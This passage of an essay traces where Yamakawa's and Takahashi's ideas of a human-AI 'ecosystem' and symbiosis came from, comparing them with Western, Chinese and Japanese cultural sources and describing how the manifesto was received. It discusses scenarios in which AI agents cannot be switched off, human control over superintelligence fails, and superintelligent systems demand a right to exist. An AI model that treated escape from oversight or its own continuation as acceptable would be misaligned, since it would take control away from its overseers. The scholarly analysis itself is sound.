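The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* describes a meeting that the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai opened that autumn. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute spoke there, and the participants endorsed a statement called "Cooperation for Beneficial AI". These contacts came too late to explain the 2015 note, but they could have influenced Takahashi's 2018 scenarios and Yamakawa's 2019 peacekeeping system.

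One contact from that year did lead to a citation. According to a participant's report for the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa's laboratory was helping with a competition run by the Czech company GoodAI, and GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa, sat on a panel with Kanai in Tokyo. In 2024 Yamakawa cited GoodAI's manifesto for a resilient civilisation among recent ideas on how people might adapt.

In March 2023 Kanai's company, Araya, and the London company Conjecture held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. At about that time, Yamakawa stopped assuming that people could control superintelligence, so the conference is an obvious possible cause. But anyone who followed the news had other reasons to become more worried about control. Millions of people had just seen from ChatGPT how fast the technology was moving. In a column about Yamakawa, the Indian broadcaster NDTV recalled that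 in the same year Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development, and hundreds of AI leaders warned of extinction.

By mid-2024 the AI Alignment Network had strong links abroad. In his talk that June, Takahashi listed Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety in the United States, as an external adviser. The network held webinars with leading researchers and was about to start the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that machine translation let Japanese researchers read recent papers almost completely. Language may still have kept many of them out of English-language debates, as Takahashi's remark about their minor presence in the field suggests, but the language barrier is a poor reason to think that Yamakawa's circle worked in isolation after about 2017.

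### Did the ecosystem scenario originate in Japan?

Inoue writes that the ecosystem scenario originated in Japan. Her source is the Future of Life Institute interview, which includes Yamakawa's 2015 note. She adds that systematic reviews of possible futures have recognised the scenario, but both works she cites for this are by Takahashi, who defined it.

Takahashi in turn credits Yamakawa for the idea that an AI ecosystem would be impossible to shut down and hard to predict. The text cites a 2017 work, but the only Yamakawa paper in the English translation's reference list is his 2019 paper on peacekeeping, which appeared after the Japanese original. Yamakawa and Takahashi also thanked each other for advice on their papers. They probably worked out the scenario together, but the published record does not show exactly who contributed what.

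English-language writers had described ecosystems of interacting programs much earlier. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, compared biological ecosystems, markets and a self-modifying program called EURISKO as ways to produce software more capable than anything people could design directly. They favoured a market in which programs deal with each other. Drexler later proposed comprehensive AI services. The uploads Hanson described in 1994 also depend on each other through trade and law.

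Both works differ somewhat from what Yamakawa had in mind. Miller and Drexler wanted better software and were not asking how people would survive alongside it, and in Hanson's economy people mostly retire.

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) comes much closer, and it dates from October 2014, nine months before Yamakawa's note. Veitas and Weinbaum describe a future society as a network of people, machines with different degrees of autonomy, and organisations that combine both. They call society "sociotechnological", by which they mean living with technology and being disposed to symbiotic relations with it. Like Yamakawa, they expected humans to merge partly with machines, and they valued diversity as a way to cope with change too fast to predict.

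Veitas and Weinbaum were also more radical about government than Yamakawa. They wanted temporary coalitions, formed around shared interests as in open-source software projects, to replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states. Yamakawa's ecosystem had a superintelligence above it and people choosing its basic direction. Veitas and Weinbaum also assumed that technology would make resources so abundant that nobody would have to compete for them, whereas Takahashi's agents still need energy and computing time, so they can come into conflict.

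Yamakawa knew of the two authors by June 2024, when he cited their later paper, from 2017, on how values might emerge as an intelligence develops. There is no sign that he knew their work in 2015. If he did not, this is a good example of convergence, and the English version came first.

How much of Inoue's claim is correct depends on what she means by the scenario. Takahashi's definition combines two conditions, technical limits on a singleton and agents that nobody can switch off. None of the earlier works combines them, and Takahashi seems to have been the first to distinguish this scenario from a multipolar one. But Inoue describes a looser scenario, a network of AI systems, people and companies that complement each other and are as robust as a natural ecosystem. Veitas and Weinbaum had already described most of this looser scenario.

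Yamakawa wrote down his idea in July 2015, before most of the other English-language work. Drexler's services model, Critch's account and cooperative AI all date from December 2016 or later, so they could not have been its source.

### Spirits, Astro Boy and eight million gods

Yamakawa has described the role of Japanese culture in his work in different ways. When the Future of Life Institute asked him in 2017 whether the Japanese see AI differently, he first said that people everywhere have more in common than not, then mentioned Astro Boy and the idea that all things have spirits. The June 2024 paper describes its field as independent of any particular culture or ideology, though Yamakawa admits near the end that being Japanese must have influenced his work and may have biased it. A year later, the announcement of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* presented Japanese tradition as part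 of what made the initiative distinctive.

The core of the proposal had changed much less than this in a year. But the announcement had a different purpose. It was meant to persuade people to sign, and appealing to a national tradition can help with that.

Some of the signatories seem to have been influenced by Japanese culture. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Matsubara said yes almost by reflex when Yamakawa asked him to sign, and he traced this to reading and watching Astro Boy as a child. He has called building Astro Boy his personal goal. This is good evidence of why Matsubara welcomed the idea, but not of where Yamakawa got it.

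At the same event, participants compared a desirable society of AI systems to the "eight million gods" of Shinto, the countless spirits believed to inhabit nature. They drew on Shinto to argue that many AI systems with different values would make for more stable coexistence than a single ruling system. But Hanson and Drexler also preferred many systems to one, without appealing to polytheism. Since 2015, Yamakawa has based his own argument for diversity on survival, and on the 2025 panel he used biodiversity as his example.

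His sources tell the same story. None of the 23 works in the June 2024 paper is about Japanese religion, philosophy or animation.

Researchers have also questioned whether the Japanese are especially fond of robots. In 2007 the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported a survey of 467 people from seven countries, about half of them recruited through online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was trying out robots and found that the staff soon stopped using them.

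By contrast, in a 2024 Ipsos poll cited by NDTV, 25% of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with 64% of Americans. The two surveys covered different topics 17 years apart, so they do not really contradict each other. Neither measured whether people would share power with machines. Someone may feel relaxed about an AI product because they see it as an ordinary tool, and Yamakawa has complained that Japanese people underestimate the danger.

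Japanese culture also supports quite different ideas of symbiosis. *Society with AI Symbionts*, from the Japanese research laboratory Sony CSL, describes AI systems as "symbionts" attached to a human "host". The host remains the one with intentions and experiences, and the AI acts as an extension of that person. The Japanese government adopted principles for "human-centric" AI in 2019. If the same culture can lead people to see AI either as an extension of its owner or as an equal partner, it does not explain why Yamakawa chose the second view.

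An institutional precedent may have mattered more than belief in spirits. By 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had ethical guidelines whose ninth principle required future AI systems to follow the same ethics as AI researchers. Matsuo headed the committee responsible for them, and Yamakawa edited the society's journal. Although people still wrote the rules, the guidelines treated AI systems as capable of having duties, which is a step towards treating them as members of society.

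Yamakawa's work on the brain is another possible explanation. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI modelled on the human brain would be more likely to have humanlike behaviour and values, and would be easier for people to talk to even after it had surpassed them. One of his examples was an AI that looks after children and has to understand their feelings. His non-profit's stated vision was a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. Whatever his religion, a researcher who expects the first advanced AI to have a somewhat human mind has a good reason to think about living with it.

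### Symbiosis in America and China

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership between people and computers in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He compared it to the relationship between a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He expected people to set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, and computers to do the routine work needed to prepare for decisions.

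Licklider conceded that machines might one day do the thinking alone. He thought the partnership between people and computers before then might last 10 years or 500, and that those years could be the most creative in human history. Yamakawa hopes for a rather similar transition, from human government to joint government to government by AI. Licklider wrote about how to use the period of partnership and left what follows to others, whereas Yamakawa is mainly worried about what happens to people once AI governs.

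Most Western researchers who use the word "symbiosis" today follow Licklider's first idea. *Designing the Human-Machine Symbiosis*, by Do, Maes and colleagues, uses it for devices that extend a person's abilities, such as exoskeletons, implants and augmented reality. But some Americans use the word much as Yamakawa does. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, the futurist John M. Smart writes that people are already working with AI systems on a "symbiotic" transition in the evolution of life on Earth. The word alone is therefore poor evidence that one author influenced another.

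Softmax's and Bratton's ideas are closer to Yamakawa's recent work. His group's December 2025 paper describes emergent machine ethics as a way to put both their theories into practice, so it is partly an adaptation by the group's own account. Emergent machine ethics turns the cooperation between equals in Softmax's organic alignment into a system in which people and AI systems assess each other. But Softmax published its proposal in 2025, ten years after Yamakawa's note, so he adopted it as support for a position he already held.

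A group in Beijing provides the best comparison for the cultural explanation. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that imposing human values on superintelligence will not work. They say that people and AI systems should shape the values of a shared society together, and that people will have to change some of their own. They expect superintelligent systems to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they warn that nothing guarantees harmony. All of these views are very close to Yamakawa's.

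Zeng and colleagues also want AI to develop morality from the inside. They propose giving it a sense of self, then the ability to tell its own states from those of others, and finally empathy based on its own experience. They compare teaching an AI this way, while it is still weak enough to control, to teaching a child. Yamakawa had already written in 2019 about raising AI systems like foster children.

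They keep much more human control than Yamakawa does, because they think an AI system acting on its own idea of justice may choose badly when moral principles conflict. In their proposal, outside oversight sets limits that AI systems may not cross, and people make the final decision. But they also expect a superintelligence to outgrow human supervision, and they do not say how people could enforce the limits on it. Yamakawa avoids this problem by assuming that control will fail.

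The Chinese paper has 57 references, including Bostrom and Russell but none of the Japanese work on symbiosis. Yamakawa's group does not cite Zeng in its ethics paper either. Zeng's group quotes the 15th- and 16th-century philosopher Wang Yangming on good and evil where the Japanese work mentions Shinto. Both groups work on brain-inspired AI and share English-language sources on the danger of AI. These common starting points could explain the resemblance without any borrowing or special role for Japanese tradition.

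### Reception abroad

English-language researchers have taken limited notice of the Japanese work. Yamakawa posted his June 2024 paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety discuss ideas. The post has a score of 6 and one comment, from Okamoto, who co-wrote the updated version. Takahashi's four scenarios were not translated into English for almost five years, so few foreign researchers could have read them before 2023.

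Three of the manifesto's nine first signatories worked abroad or had mainly foreign careers: Yampolskiy, Miller and Evan Miyazono, who runs the non-profit Atlas Computing. Miller co-wrote the 1988 work on computational ecosystems with Drexler. His signature connects the two traditions, but only in 2025, and he had his own reasons to sign. He has argued that the main danger is one party gaining unchecked power, and that well-designed institutions can prevent this much as the separation of powers does in a state.

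Signing does not mean accepting the whole programme either. Yampolskiy's doubts about AI monitors apply directly to Yamakawa's immune system.

The Japan Times (2025) published an opinion column on the manifesto within a week of its launch, and NDTV carried the column in India. The columnist found merit in thinking of machines as colleagues and called the proposal a timely contribution to a neglected debate. She also responded to the manifesto's central sentence with "Well, kumbaya" and expected Yamakawa's comments to be ignored. She used the manifesto mainly to argue for more independent research on AI risks, which people who reject symbiosis could also support.

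The Japanese group has also presented its ideas at international conference workshops in Pennsylvania in 2025 and Singapore in 2026. Inoue's paper came out of the Singapore workshop. So far, the workshops have given Japanese authors a place to publish in English more than they have led foreign researchers to build on their work.

Some English-language thinkers have moved closer to symbiosis. At the first dialogue, participants noted that Bostrom now stresses the need for people to build trustworthy relationships with AI systems, but they did not claim credit for this. One participant, who writes as bioshok, attributed it partly to the spread of language models such as ChatGPT. Matsubara thought that people were changing their view of AI as they saw it respond flexibly in conversation. If they are right, people in different countries are now moving towards similar ideas because they use the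 same products, which will make resemblances from these years even harder to trace to a single source.
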